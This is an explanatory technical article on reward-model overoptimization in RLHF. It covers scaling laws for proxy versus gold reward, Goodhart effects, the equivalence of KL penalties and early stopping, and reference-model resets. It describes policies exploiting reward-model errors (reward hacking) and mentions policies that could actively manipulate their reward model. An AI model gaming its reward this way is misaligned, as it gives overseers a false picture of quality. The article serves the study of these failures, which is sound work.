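# How training settings in RLHF affect reward overoptimization and the alignment tax

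## How does true quality rise and fall as training continues?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the policy, to score well with a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they prefer. The policy's score, the proxy reward, tends to keep rising throughout training. The gold reward, meaning true quality, usually rises with it at first, then flattens and falls. Overoptimization is the period when the proxy reward is still rising but the gold reward is falling. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall closely enough to fit an equation to it, and much later work starts from their curve.

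It is still easy to produce a run in which true quality rises and then falls. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to mark each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger, more expensive one both graded the model on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell far more steeply, dropping about 21 points from a peak near step 200 to the end of the run at step 600.

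An imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are wrong, but it ranks every pair of outputs correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The paper also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the outputs that optimization makes more common.

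### A reward model in place of the raters

Tracing the curve with human raters would have cost too much. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split at two standard errors takes about 2,500 comparisons, and differences between neighboring checkpoints are often that small. Fitting a curve requires such estimates at many points in a run, and studying what shifts the curve requires many runs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy, but described the method as slow and expensive.

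Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. They worked in the same setting as InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, and took its 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompts with a policy and labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, without adding noise. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

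They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, against each proxy and measured the gold score during optimization. The RL runs used PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard policy-gradient algorithm of classic RLHF. The main runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model; only one experiment varied that penalty. The researchers shifted all scores to give the starting policy an average of zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold reward of 1 means an average gain of one standard deviation.

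The three researchers acknowledge that their design captures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people really want. Their gold and proxy models also come from the same GPT-3 family and may miss the same flaws. If they do, a synthetic run could appear to go better than human raters would judge it.

### The two fitted curves

The horizontal axis of the curve shows how far the policy's output distribution has drifted from that of the reference model, which here is the policy before RL. KL divergence measures this drift in nats, and Gao and colleagues used its square root, d = √KL.

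Bai and colleagues had already explained why the square root is the natural scale. KL is at its minimum, zero, when two models agree, so for a small change in the policy it grows with the square of the change. The starting policy hasn't been optimized for reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a peak, and reward grows in direct proportion to the change. Reward should therefore grow in proportion to √KL. In their experiments, proxy scores were nearly linear in √KL for most of training.

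The gold reward bends away from the straight line. For RL, Gao and colleagues fitted

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

and for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(a − b d).

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and a and b are coefficients fitted separately for each method (the original paper writes them α and β). Roughly, a sets how fast R rises, and b sets how strongly the curve bends downward. Best-of-n involves no training. The policy writes n answers, and the method keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The KL for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

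These curves average over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can be erratic. One prompt was the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, a small proxy's highest-scoring answer was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher, at 0.90, but which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the highest-scoring answer was a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

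Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n law more strictly than their RL law. They chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL), then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where the prediction held. For RL, they fitted the coefficients on the low-KL part of each run and extrapolated, but they had already seen all the data when they chose the form of the equation.

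The RL form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the very start of training. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting curve extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d requires a third coefficient, and the best fits had exponents so small that the curve was nearly logarithmic anyway.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the same RL curve to DPO, IPO and SLiC, three methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments of summaries in place of gold reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d (√KL), essentially the best-of-n form, fit about equally well. The evidence that quality rises and then falls as √KL grows is therefore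 stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape, including its logarithm.

### Where the peak lies

The RL law gives the peak in two lines. Its derivative is

R′(d) = a − b ln d − b,

which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. Writing d* for the distance at the peak and R* for the gold reward there,

d* = exp(a/b − 1) and R* = d*(a − b(a/b − 1)) = b d*.

The KL at the peak is the square of d*, or exp(2(a/b − 1)).

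With illustrative (not fitted) values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, d* is e, about 2.72, so the peak comes at a KL of about 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of about 1.36. Lowering b to 0.4 with a unchanged moves the peak to about 20 nats and raises its gold reward to about 1.79. Cutting b by a fifth therefore raises the best attainable quality by about a third, but multiplies the KL at which it occurs by 2.7. Because the peak's location is much more sensitive to b than its height is, a modest error in estimating b would misplace the peak badly.

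The RL curve has the same shape whatever the coefficients are, once distance and gain are each divided by their values at the peak. If x is the distance divided by d*, the fraction of the peak gain is x(1 − ln x). For best-of-n, which peaks at d = a/(2b), the fraction is x(2 − x), where x is the distance divided by a/(2b).

| Distance d, as a multiple of the peak distance | Share of peak gain, RL law | Share of peak gain, best-of-n law |
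|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 96% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 97% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 61% | 0% |
| 2.72 | 0% | below zero |

True quality changes slowly near its peak, so missing the peak distance by 20% loses very little of the gain. For larger errors, overshooting is worse than undershooting under the RL law. Stopping at half the peak distance forfeits 15% of the gain, while stopping at twice the peak distance forfeits 39%. At about 2.7 times the peak distance, the policy is no better by the gold standard than when RL began. Nobody sees the gold curve in a real run, so finding the peak there is a separate problem.

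### From distance to training steps

In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, the square root of KL, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Steady movement in one direction would produce this pattern. In a random walk, the squared distance, and therefore KL, would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

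The distance from the starting model, shown on the horizontal axis, is therefore roughly proportional to the number of training steps. If gold reward peaks at step 1,000, then according to the table its gain would fall to 61% of the peak by step 2,000 and to zero by about step 2,700. How fast the distance grows depends on the optimizer's settings. For example, PPO discourages large moves away from a recent copy of the policy, and Gao and colleagues note that this also makes the distance from the starting model grow much more slowly.

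### What moves the curve

With a larger reward model, true quality peaks higher and farther from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues fixed the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and could fit the RL results using the same a for every proxy size and varying only b. As the proxy grew, b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The illustrative pair above, with the same a and a lower b, shows the kind of shift that a larger reward model brings. In the best-of-n fits, both coefficients changed smoothly with size.

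More comparison data also helped, but the coefficients did not follow a clean trend as the data grew. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, which corresponds to a validation loss of 0.693. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, barely below the 0.686 from a single pass, whereas one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization about equally well, regardless of how they reached it.

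Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL in both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. Two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, but newer results from Yang and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against one fixed judge and found no trend with size in how far the gold score fell from its peak to its average over the last 200 steps. The drops were 3.5, 4.7 and 3.0 points respectively on medical questions, and 15.9, 21.6 and 17.1 points on science questions.

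Rafailov and colleagues did see a strong effect of size. Their 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost at once, and their 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized much less. The two findings are compatible because in methods such as DPO the policy is also its own implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Replacing the reward model partway through changes the curve as well, at least on paper. Suppose a developer trains a new reward model on fresh feedback k times and lets the policy cover a distance of d/k against each one. If a and b stay the same every time and the distances add up, the RL law becomes

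R(d) = d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

The extra term equals b d ln k, and both the peak distance and the peak reward grow k-fold. Gao and colleagues derived this result under simplifying assumptions rather than measuring it. They expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds, since the law breaks down at very short distances.

### Why the proxy fails in two ways

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their two coefficients using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy, which divides the law into several effects.

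Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for high noise. If both parts are normally distributed, the fraction of any proxy gain that is real equals Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, a policy that gains 2 points of proxy reward has gained 1 point of gold reward. Quality falls short of the score, but under these assumptions it never declines as the score rises. Gao and colleagues tie this effect to a. Proxy scores rise roughly linearly with d, and how far a falls below that line's slope measures the part of the gain that was noise.

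Something else must cause the decline, and they expect it to be mainly extremal Goodhart. As the policy changes, its answers move outside the range on which the reward model was trained. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the training data, so the reward model learned to favor length and continues to do so far past the point where more words help. They attribute b mostly to this effect, which would explain why b shrinks as reward models grow, since larger models generalize better to unfamiliar answers.

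The split is not entirely clean. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post that announced *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a reader doubted that Goodhart effects would separate so neatly into terms. The reply was that only a subset of regressional Goodhart does, and that the rest is "a bit blurry". Reading a as a measure of noise also suits best-of-n better than RL. In the best-of-n law, a is the initial slope, but in the RL law the initial slope is infinite, and the ratio of a to b would change if KL were measured in bits instead of nats.

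The other two effects in the taxonomy matter little here. Causal Goodhart, in which the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, would look much like regressional Goodhart in these data. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, and Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to do that. They warned that their laws might break down once policies are strong enough.

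### Why KL cannot compare optimizers

KL gives clean trends for one method with one set of settings, but it is a misleading way to compare methods. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO builds each step on the last, and its KL grows with the square of the number of steps. PPO therefore needs far more KL to improve the policy, and also far more to make it worse. Some changes to the policy, such as a shift in wording that the reward model ignores, can also add KL without changing either the proxy or the gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can move both rewards a lot while adding little KL.

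When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. RL began with a larger gap between gold and proxy reward but reached a higher gold peak than best-of-n. Ranking the methods by reward per nat would have put best-of-n clearly ahead.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since computed the most reward any method could gain at a given KL. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and the related method GRPO fell well short. The same KL, such as ten nats, therefore reflects a different amount of optimization under PPO than under best-of-n.

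The formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues also qualifies the square-root rule. With an ideal optimizer, the gain in the optimized reward equals β, the weight on the KL penalty, times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the trained and reference models. This corrects √KL scaling in the general case, although the paper presents it as a refutation. When rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is exactly σ√(2 KL), and for small shifts away from the reference model it is approximately that.

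### How much optimization the preference data can support

Theory of this kind usually takes the reward model as given. For example, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the square-root bound from proxy reward to gold reward, subtracting a term for the proxy's overestimates, but the bound does not include the amount of data used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues varied that amount and found no clean law for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one, in which the achievable gain in gold reward is of order √min(log M, K) for M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats.

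They derive it from a stripped-down model. There is a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The developer sees M pairwise comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come, and must then pick a response. The starting policy knows nothing about rewards. No policy within the budget can gain more than

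σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, one of which uses the policy's drift from its starting point. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response is a random normal draw with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality relates averages under two distributions to the KL divergence K between them, and it caps the gain at K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K), the familiar square-root rule.

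The comparison data also limit how high the reward can go. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one yields an average reward. Even perfect use of the data can do no better than picking the best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, and the expected maximum grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

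Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a factor of √2 of the upper bound as the budgets grow. They take √(2M) responses, compare every pair among them, draw a random subset of about e^K admissible ones, and choose the top-ranked member. The same order of growth holds when the labels are noisy.

Under this law, reward grows slowly with data. With σ and p both set to 1 for illustration, the maximum gain is 4.45 with 10,000 comparisons and 5.39 with a million, so a hundredfold increase in labeling raises the limit by about a fifth. The minimum in the formula implies that drift K should grow like log M. If K grows more slowly, some of the information in the data goes unused, and if it grows faster, the extra drift doesn't improve quality. Taken at face value, the formula justifies about 2.3 more nats of drift for each tenfold increase in comparisons.

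The theory explains why true quality has a ceiling, but not why it falls with further optimization. In the construction that attains the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the data, and for such a proxy expected gold reward always equals expected proxy reward. Optimizing harder would eventually stop helping, but it would never reduce true quality. The fall must therefore come from proxies that, like real reward models, are overconfident about answers for which there is little evidence.

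Aouad and colleagues scaled up Gao's experimental design. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n, then looked for the function of M that best fit these peaks.

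With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. It explained 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the 4-billion-parameter proxy. When noise changed about a third of the labels, it explained less of the variance for the two smaller proxies, between 94.7% and 96.3%.

These fits firmly exclude growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are weaker evidence for √log M over log M. For the 0.6-billion proxy, log M fit equally well, at 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit marginally better. The advantage of √log M was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The two forms are hard to distinguish because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over one doubling a square root is almost a straight line.

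Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Because the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts grew together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The fits concern only the height of the peak, so the advice about where to set K rests on the theory.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and tilting but did not train a policy, which they leave to future work. Tilting reweights a fixed pool of sampled answers so that those with high proxy reward count for more. This approximates the policy that KL-penalized RL would reach if it optimized perfectly. The upper bound in their model covers any policy, however it was produced, but PPO gains much less reward per nat than best-of-n. A budget in nats that suits best-of-n could therefore stop a PPO run well before true quality peaks.

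## Why can a KL penalty act like early stopping?

A developer can limit drift in two ways. One is early stopping, which means ending the run, or keeping an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), before the proxy reward has stopped rising. The other is a penalty. Instead of the proxy reward r alone, training then maximizes

average r − β KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, and β, the KL coefficient, is the price in reward of one nat of drift.

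When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient β, the penalty gave no gain in true quality beyond what stopping sooner would have given. We might expect the penalty to do better, because it acts on every update and should favor changes that increase reward a lot with little drift, whereas stopping only ends the run.

### One gold curve for every β

Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several values of the KL penalty coefficient β, and plotted proxy and gold reward against KL. The gold curves overlapped, so a policy's KL predicted its gold reward regardless of β. KL rose more or less steadily during training and leveled off under the higher penalties. The penalty therefore determined where on the shared curve a run ended, but it didn't raise the KL–gold frontier, which is the best gold reward reached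 at each KL. For this reason, they described the penalty's effect on gold reward as akin to early stopping.

At the same KL, runs with the penalty earned more proxy reward than runs without it, but no more gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was wider. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs for this reason.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that its KL penalty result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and it uses the defaults for most of PPO's settings. A reader of Leo Gao's LessWrong post announcing the paper asked for details and was told that some other settings had not produced the effect, but that it had recurred in other environments.

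Gao and colleagues nonetheless rely on the finding to some extent. To suggest why larger policies overoptimize no faster than smaller ones, they cite a 2022 result by Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley, who showed that RL with a KL penalty amounts to Bayesian inference with the reference model as the prior. The runs Gao and colleagues were discussing had no penalty. In a footnote, they justify applying the result anyway because the KL penalty and early stopping had turned out equivalent in their setting.

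### The penalized optimum

There is a mathematical reason to expect a KL penalty to act somewhat like early stopping. The reason is easiest to see with a single prompt and a fixed list of possible answers, where the policy is just a probability for each answer.

Take the penalized objective first. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where y is an answer and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

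average r − β KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this proof. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 with β = 1 and 7.4 with β = 0.5. Because only r/β matters, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β copied from another project therefore means little unless the two reward models use the same scale.

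### The path without a penalty

Without the penalty, training maximizes r alone. A softmax policy stores a number, called a logit, for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. An ordinary gradient step moves the logits in the direction that raises reward fastest for a small change in the logits. A natural gradient step instead uses the direction that raises reward fastest for a small change in the output distribution.

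For a single prompt the natural gradient is remarkably simple. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) derives the update for one sampled answer. Apart from a constant that cancels out, it raises that answer's logit in proportion to its reward divided by its probability. Averaged over many samples, the chance of drawing the answer cancels the division, which leaves the reward itself. Each logit therefore rises at a rate equal to its answer's reward, and after training for time t the policy is

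π_t(y) = π₀(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z_t.

This is the penalized optimum with t in place of 1/β, so stopping an unpenalized run at time t gives the same policy as training to convergence with a penalty of β = 1/t.

A KL penalty and early stopping have similar effects on ln(π/π₀), the log of the factor by which an answer's probability has changed. Training without a penalty adds the answer's reward r to this quantity per unit of time, up to a constant shared by all answers. With a penalty, the policy reaches its optimum when shifting probability from one answer to another would no longer increase the reward by more than it increases the penalty. At that point, ln(π/π₀) equals r/β, again up to a shared constant.

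Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved the same correspondence for decisions made over many steps, which is closer to how a language model writes one token at a time. Their policies have a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state, and their divergence weights the KL in each state by how often the policy visits that state. Under these conditions, the policy that continuous-time natural-gradient training reaches at time t is the optimum for a penalty of 1/t. Outside RL, *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses* (2019) gives an almost necessary and sufficient condition for the path of a convex optimizer to coincide with a series of penalized solutions.

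Real training moves in separate steps, and for a single prompt this changes nothing. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes a natural-gradient step with learning rate η (the setting that scales the size of each step) as the solution of a small penalized problem of its own, in which the new policy maximizes η times the average reward minus its KL from the previous policy. The solution multiplies each probability by exp(ηr) and rescales. After k steps the total factor is exp(kηr), so t = kη and the matching penalty is

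β = 1/(kη).

The equivalent KL penalty depends on the learning rate and the number of steps only through their product, t. Fifteen steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 150 steps at 0.01 both give t = 1.5, which matches a penalty coefficient of β = 0.67. If the learning rate changes during the run, t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

### Three answers

To see how this produces overoptimization, suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The first is useless and scores 0 on both the proxy and gold rewards. The second is good and scores 1 on both. The third exploits the reward model, with a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of −1. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01.

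| Stopping time t, no penalty | Matching β | Probability of the exploit | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 9% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 16% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 38% | 1.31 | 0.19 | 1.56 |

At first, probability moves mostly from the useless answer to the good one, and both rewards rise. The exploit's probability grows proportionally faster throughout, but it starts so small that it has little effect on either reward at first. By t = 2, the useless answer has little probability left, and the exploit is replacing the good answer. The proxy reward keeps rising toward 2, while the gold reward falls toward −1.

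Along this path, the gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the gold and proxy scores among the answers the policy currently gives. More optimization therefore helps as long as answers with higher proxy scores tend to have higher gold scores. Here the covariance falls to zero at the turning point, about t = 1.58, or β = 0.63. The two scores are positively correlated in the reference model's own answers, so checking the reward model before training would not reveal the problem.

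### How a penalized run comes to rest

The equivalence so far compares an unfinished run without a penalty to a finished run with one. In the idealized case they also share the whole route. If natural-gradient training includes the penalty, the policy still has the form π₀ exp(s r), rescaled, where s measures progress along the route. Without a penalty s equals t. With one,

s = (1 − exp(−βt)) / β,

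which begins by growing like t and levels off at 1/β. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) contains the step-by-step version. Each update shrinks the remaining gap to the optimum, measured in log probabilities, by a factor of 1 − βη. That paper uses an entropy bonus, which is a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution, but the calculation is the same for any reference model.

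With β = 0.5, the policy in the example reaches the best gold reward at about t = 3.1, roughly twice as long as it takes without a penalty. It then continues past the peak and settles at s = 2, with a gold reward of 0.48. With β = 1, it settles before the peak, with a gold reward of 0.47. To make it settle at the peak, the developer would have to choose β = 0.63 in advance.

This fits the main features of the plots from Gao and colleagues, where runs with different penalties follow one gold curve and the penalized runs slow down and stop partway along it. The formula also reproduces the early growth in KL. For small s, KL is about s²/2 times the variance of the proxy reward, so it grows with the square of the number of steps until the penalty noticeably slows it.

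A single unpenalized run passes through the optima for successive values of the KL coefficient β, so its saved checkpoints can replace a sweep over β. The penalty still helps when training goes on too long, because the policy stays near the point where it converged instead of getting steadily worse, as it would without the penalty.

### Where PPO departs from the ideal

If PPO followed the idealized path, an early-stopped policy and a penalized policy at the same KL would be identical, so all their scores would match. In the experiment, however, their proxy scores differed. The derivation therefore explains why the gold curves might overlap, but it cannot fully explain those runs.

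PPO takes ordinary gradient steps rather than natural ones. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, for a softmax policy, the ordinary gradient for each answer's logit is the answer's advantage (its reward relative to the policy's current average) multiplied by the answer's current probability and by how often the prompt appears in training. Logits therefore change faster for common prompts than for rare ones, and faster for likely answers than for unlikely ones. The natural gradient cancels the effects of answer probability and prompt frequency, which is why one value of t could describe every prompt at once.

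The second factor makes a large difference in the three-answer example. At the start, the exploit's advantage is about 2.5 times that of the good answer, but its logit rises only a twelfth as fast under the ordinary gradient because the policy rarely produces it. Following the ordinary gradient until KL reaches 0.37 nats gives a proxy reward of 0.74 and a gold reward of 0.70, with the exploit's probability still at about 1%. The penalized optimum at the same KL has a higher proxy reward, 0.78, but a gold reward of only 0.51, because it gives the exploit a probability of 9%.

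In this example, early stopping beats the penalty by a wide margin only because the rare, high-scoring answer is bad. If that answer were the best of the three, the slower growth of rare answers would hold back real improvement, and the penalized optimum would do better.

A language model also shares its parameters across prompts, so an update that improves the answer to one prompt changes the answers to others. These side effects can add KL without adding reward. The idealized policy doesn't have them because its probabilities are separate for each prompt.

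PPO also limits how far the policy moves from a recent copy of itself. Its clipped objective ignores any further gain once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio. Gao and colleagues used the common setting of 0.2, which puts the limits at 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. Clipping still restrains a run with β = 0, so the experiment compares clipping alone with clipping plus the explicit KL penalty. In the idealized case, a penalty on each step affects only speed, as the formula for a natural-gradient step shows. In practice, clipping seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and Gao and colleagues wrote that they did not know why.

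### Why a penalty might buy more proxy reward per nat

These departures suggest a reason for the higher proxy curves, though it is an inference from the algebra and not something the experiment tested.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) includes a proof that maximizing reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to maximizing it under a cap on KL, with the cap set at the KL of the penalized optimum. No policy with the same KL can therefore have a higher proxy reward than the penalized optimum. In the simple case above, any gradient method that converges on the penalized objective reaches this optimum, whatever path it takes.

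An early-stopped run ends wherever the optimizer happens to be. In a PPO run, part of the KL by then will have come from side effects that don't raise the proxy reward and from favoring answers that were already common. With a KL penalty, those side effects lower the training objective, and later updates can undo them. As a penalized run trains longer, a larger share of its KL should come from changes that raise the proxy reward. It should then score higher on the proxy than an early-stopped run at the same KL, as Gao and colleagues observed.

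This argument doesn't imply that the gold reward should improve, because a policy that uses its KL more efficiently to raise the proxy may also use it more efficiently to exploit the proxy's errors. It doesn't imply equal gold rewards either. The gold rewards differ greatly in the three-answer example, and their overlap in the experiment may have depended on that particular pair of models.

### Objections on the forum

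Two readers of leogao's post questioned how much the overlapping curves showed. One asked whether anyone had quantified the claim, in the plot's caption, that the penalty's effect is equivalent to early stopping, because curves are hard to compare by eye across plots. The same reader asked how far an early-stopped policy was from a penalized policy that had settled at the same KL. If the two were close, they had probably learned the same thing.

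The team replied that it based the claim on the overlap between the gold curves, which meant that early stopping alone could reach any point on the frontier. It did not have the distance between the two policies available, and it was less confident in this result than in others in the paper.

Training with a KL penalty and stopping early produced different policies that the gold model happened to score alike. The policies must have been different because their proxy rewards differed at the same KL, although they seemed roughly the same when judged by gold reward alone.

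That objection is sound because KL from the reference model measures only how far a policy has moved, and two policies can move equally far in different directions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also argues that the extra proxy reward implies a different policy. It still concludes that explicit and implicit KL regularization probably matter about equally, so long as a run has one or the other. The overlapping curves support that conclusion for average gold reward in this one setting, but they don't show how the two policies would behave on prompts unlike those in the experiment.

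The second reader then argued that the equivalence must fail as reward models improve. A very large proxy trained on plenty of data would be nearly identical to the gold model, so if penalized runs still got more proxy reward per nat of KL, they would have to get more gold reward per nat too.

The response guessed that runs with higher penalties take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that "those extra steps do something weird." The additional proxy reward might come entirely from exploiting the reward model during those steps. If so, it would disappear once reward models became good enough. The proxy curves would then coincide, and the gold curves would never separate.

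The two positions make different predictions, and the equivalence between a penalty and a cap on KL helps us judge which is more likely. That equivalence holds for any reward, including a perfect one. So if PPO wastes some of its KL, a fully converged penalized run should keep an advantage even with a flawless reward model, and that advantage would be a real gain in quality. The response would be right if PPO wasted very little. The three-answer example shows how both effects could occur together. Extra steps give rare answers time to become more likely, which always raises the proxy reward but raises the gold reward only when those answers are good.

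### Resetting the reference model

The same algebra applies to reference resets, in which the developer replaces the reference model with the current policy partway through training, so that the penalty starts again from zero. Resets were originally meant to keep the KL term from outweighing the reward late in a run.

Suppose that each round of training converges before the next reset. The first round ends at π₀ exp(r/β), rescaled. The second starts from that policy, treats it as the reference, and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the policy is

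π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/(β/k)).

Training for k rounds with penalty β has the same optimum as a single round with penalty β/k, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For example, five rounds at β = 0.3 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.06. If β differs between rounds, 1/β for the equivalent single round is the sum of 1/β over all the rounds.

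A natural-gradient step is the extreme case of resetting the reference policy. It maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, so each step is a complete round of penalized training followed by a reset. The number of rounds then plays the role of training time. With a fixed reference, the policy eventually stops changing, but regular resets remove that stopping point. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the gold reward is 0.47 after one round, 0.48 after two and 0.19 after three. The round after the first reset carries the policy past the peak in gold reward, and the round after the second leaves it worse than the original model, whose gold reward was 0.29.

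Resets can also hide this drift from a developer who watches only the KL in the training objective. At the end of those three rounds, the KL from the current reference looks stable at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.18 nats, while the KL from the original model grows from 0.15 to 0.68 to 1.56 nats. To track total drift, the developer has to keep the original model and measure against it.

The formula describes only where rounds end up if they converge. In practice, they may not converge, and PPO-style updates may not follow the ideal path between resets. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward roughly matched the formula's prediction, but the gold reward was considerably higher with resets than with a single weaker penalty.

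## When does a KL penalty do more than early stopping, or less?

OpenAI's InstructGPT team trained policies with several values of the KL coefficient β and asked people to rate the answers. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. These results give a usable range for one reward model, but they don't show whether the penalty did anything a shorter run would not have.

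The same pattern would appear if a penalty and early stopping were exactly equivalent. In the three-answer example, suppose every run in a sweep lasts until t = 3. Without a penalty, the policy goes past the peak in gold reward and ends at 0.19. With β = 2, it hardly moves and ends at 0.39. With β = 0.5, it ends at 0.51, almost exactly at the peak. The middle value gives the highest gold reward, but an unpenalized run passes through all three policies, so stopping it earlier could have produced the best one.

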